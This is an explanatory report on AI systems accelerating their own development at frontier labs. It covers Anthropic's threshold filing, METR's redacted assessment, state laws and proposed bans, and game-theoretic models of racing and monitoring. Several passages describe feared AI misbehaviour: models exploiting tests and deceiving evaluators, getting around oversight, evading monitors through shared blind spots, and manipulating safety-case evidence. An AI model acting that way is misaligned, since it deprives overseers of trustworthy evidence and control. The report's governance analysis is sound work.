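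On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model. But the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the expected acceleration, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

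A good reason to allow forecasts is that a developer might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Anthropic warned of this in its first filing, in October, and added a week later that it had already happened.

Meeting the threshold triggers several of Anthropic's plans, including ambitious security research, tests of its models' alignment and better internal testing of its safeguards. The plan most likely to reveal a self-training population is to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training processes or data that conflict with the company's published principles for its models. An AI that shares the agents' blind spots could still miss what they have learned.

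Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once a model crosses the threshold, if the public version of a report has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. This makes it more likely that someone outside the company would learn of a closed loop, although a training run could start and finish between two reports.

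None of these measures automatically stops training. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether development continues, with approval from the board and a separate trust in some cases. Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on its competitors. For example, it will delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In an update to the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it may also pause in any other circumstances, but it is not required to.

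OpenAI has used a higher threshold with a stricter consequence. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reached the critical level for self-improvement if it was a superhuman research agent, or if it sped up progress for several months so that a generation of improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that level, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

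### METR's assessment and its redactions

Anthropic invited METR to examine its data before the filing. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

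The estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If the causes simply add up, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. METR's main measure is an index of benchmark scores, which could exaggerate the improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow.

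According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remained in control and used AI mostly as a research assistant. METR's assessment is therefore evidence of faster development, not of a closed loop, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. A description detailed enough to verify a self-improving system might also allow others to copy it.

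In August, Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true figure exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

Even with this access, experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by mid-July. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought after the November assessment that it had. A threshold would be hard for a regulator to enforce if specialists with private data can't agree on whether it has been crossed.

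METR can publish criticism but has no authority over training. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

### State laws and proposed bans

California, New York and Illinois have laws that apply to large developers whether or not they volunteer for scrutiny. The details below on California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), those on Illinois from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and those on the proposed bans from Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

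| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | How it might reveal self-training | How it might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | Risk summaries or a whistleblower | Penalties for breaking these duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | An incident report | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
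| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | An audit | Pressure from an auditor's findings |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law; introduced in September 2026 | A ban on superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development | Depends on enforcement | The ban or the pause |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | A proposal for the next Congress | A ban on AI that builds better AI | Depends on enforcement | The ban, if the definition covers it |

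California's law deals most directly with the problem. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks. But developers make the assessments themselves, so the state would learn about a self-training population only if the developer had recognised it as a risk.

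Incident reports are even less likely to reveal gradual harm. The safety scores of the Absolute Zero models fell over hundreds of training steps, and no single step would have looked like an incident. New York's shorter deadline helps only after someone has noticed a problem.

In an annual audit, auditors could run fixed safety tests on saved versions of a model and find a decline in safety that the company had missed, even if no incident had occurred. But a problem that began at a random time of year would continue for six months on average before the next audit.

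The proposed bans could stop training outright, but their scope depends on how they define AI that improves itself. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the superintelligence bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, called the narrower ban a priority in November. Read literally, a ban on AI that builds better AI would cover a programming assistant that helps write training software. A ban limited to fully autonomous development would exempt any company that had a person approve each step, even if that person could no longer follow what the system was doing.

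Voluntary federal guidance has a similar gap. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out that most governance frameworks assume a person can observe, evaluate and intervene. Its leading example is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework.

### Whether to start when a rival might

A developer that wants to hold back also has to consider what its competitors will do. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models the choice as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. A player that starts recursive self-improvement gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both players. In the simplest version, the damage doubles if both start. In another, a second project adds no danger because either every such project would end in disaster or none would.

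The table shows one player's payoff. The game is symmetrical, so the other player faces the same choices.

| Who starts | Risks add up, *r* = 0.25 | Risks add up, *r* = 0.75 | Risks add up, *r* = 1.5 | Shared risk, *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| This player only | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The rival only | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

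When *r* is 0.75, each player does better by starting, whatever the rival does. Starting yields −0.5 rather than −0.75 if the rival starts, and 0.25 rather than 0 if it doesn't. Both players therefore start and lose 0.5 each, although both would have had 0 if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which people often use to describe the AI race. It applies only when *r* is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both players gain even when both start. Above 1, starting hurts the player who does it, so neither needs an agreement to refrain.

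In the shared-risk version, by contrast, the player should match the rival. If the rival starts, joining in reduces the player's loss from 1.5 to 0.5, but if the rival refrains, the player should too. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each might as well light candles if the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

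The decision then depends on how likely the rival is to start. Conitzer's payoffs imply that starting is the better choice when that probability exceeds 1 − 1/*r*. This threshold is one in three when *r* is 1.5 and 90% when *r* is 10. A player who thinks the danger is very large should therefore hold back unless the rival is almost certain to go ahead. Credible information about rivals also matters more here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player starts whatever the rival does. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions.

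Monitoring could supply that information, within limits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pact between two countries that can resume racing if they catch each other cheating in time. Suppose racing is worth 0 to each country, mutual restraint 2 and undetected cheating 4. A country pays for monitoring whether or not it cheats, so cheating is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of escaping timely detection. If the time available for detection halves, monitoring has to become twice as intensive to keep the same odds. As that time shrinks further, monitoring eventually costs more than the pact is worth. The pact can fail even when monitoring is worth its cost, because racing remains a stable outcome if each country expects the other to race.

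### Restraint or human direction

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. Two of the reasons @IT reports apply directly to self-training. The first is that models may learn to exploit weaknesses in their tests and deceive their evaluators. The second is that frequent retraining makes it harder to filter data, isolate systems and monitor them without mistakes. The small experiments on co-trained judges give the first concern some support.

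*OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports a similar position from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wants development to go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows, and expects that voluntary policies may have to become mandatory standards. Conitzer is more doubtful that anyone could establish such confidence yet. In October, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead. Its suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to ensuring AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they varied this much because the participants had completely different outcomes in mind.

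People can support the continued use of AI in AI research without accepting a loss of control. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity supports laws against letting AI develop its successors with little practical oversight. But the employee objects to treating all use of AI in AI research this way, because broad restrictions could block progress in medicine and weaken economic growth and national security. Anthropic's policy adds that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on leading models.

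That argument also suits a company with a commercial reason to continue. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals without it. The argument may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to want outside evidence about what rivals are doing.

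Both sides want people to keep real control, so it matters a great deal whether people would still direct the work in practice as AI does more of it. Conitzer doubts that judges often overrule software that labels a defendant "high-risk", and expects people to find it even harder to overrule an advanced AI that argues its successor is safe. To address the same danger, Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the research behind a safety case, developers across the industry consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence.
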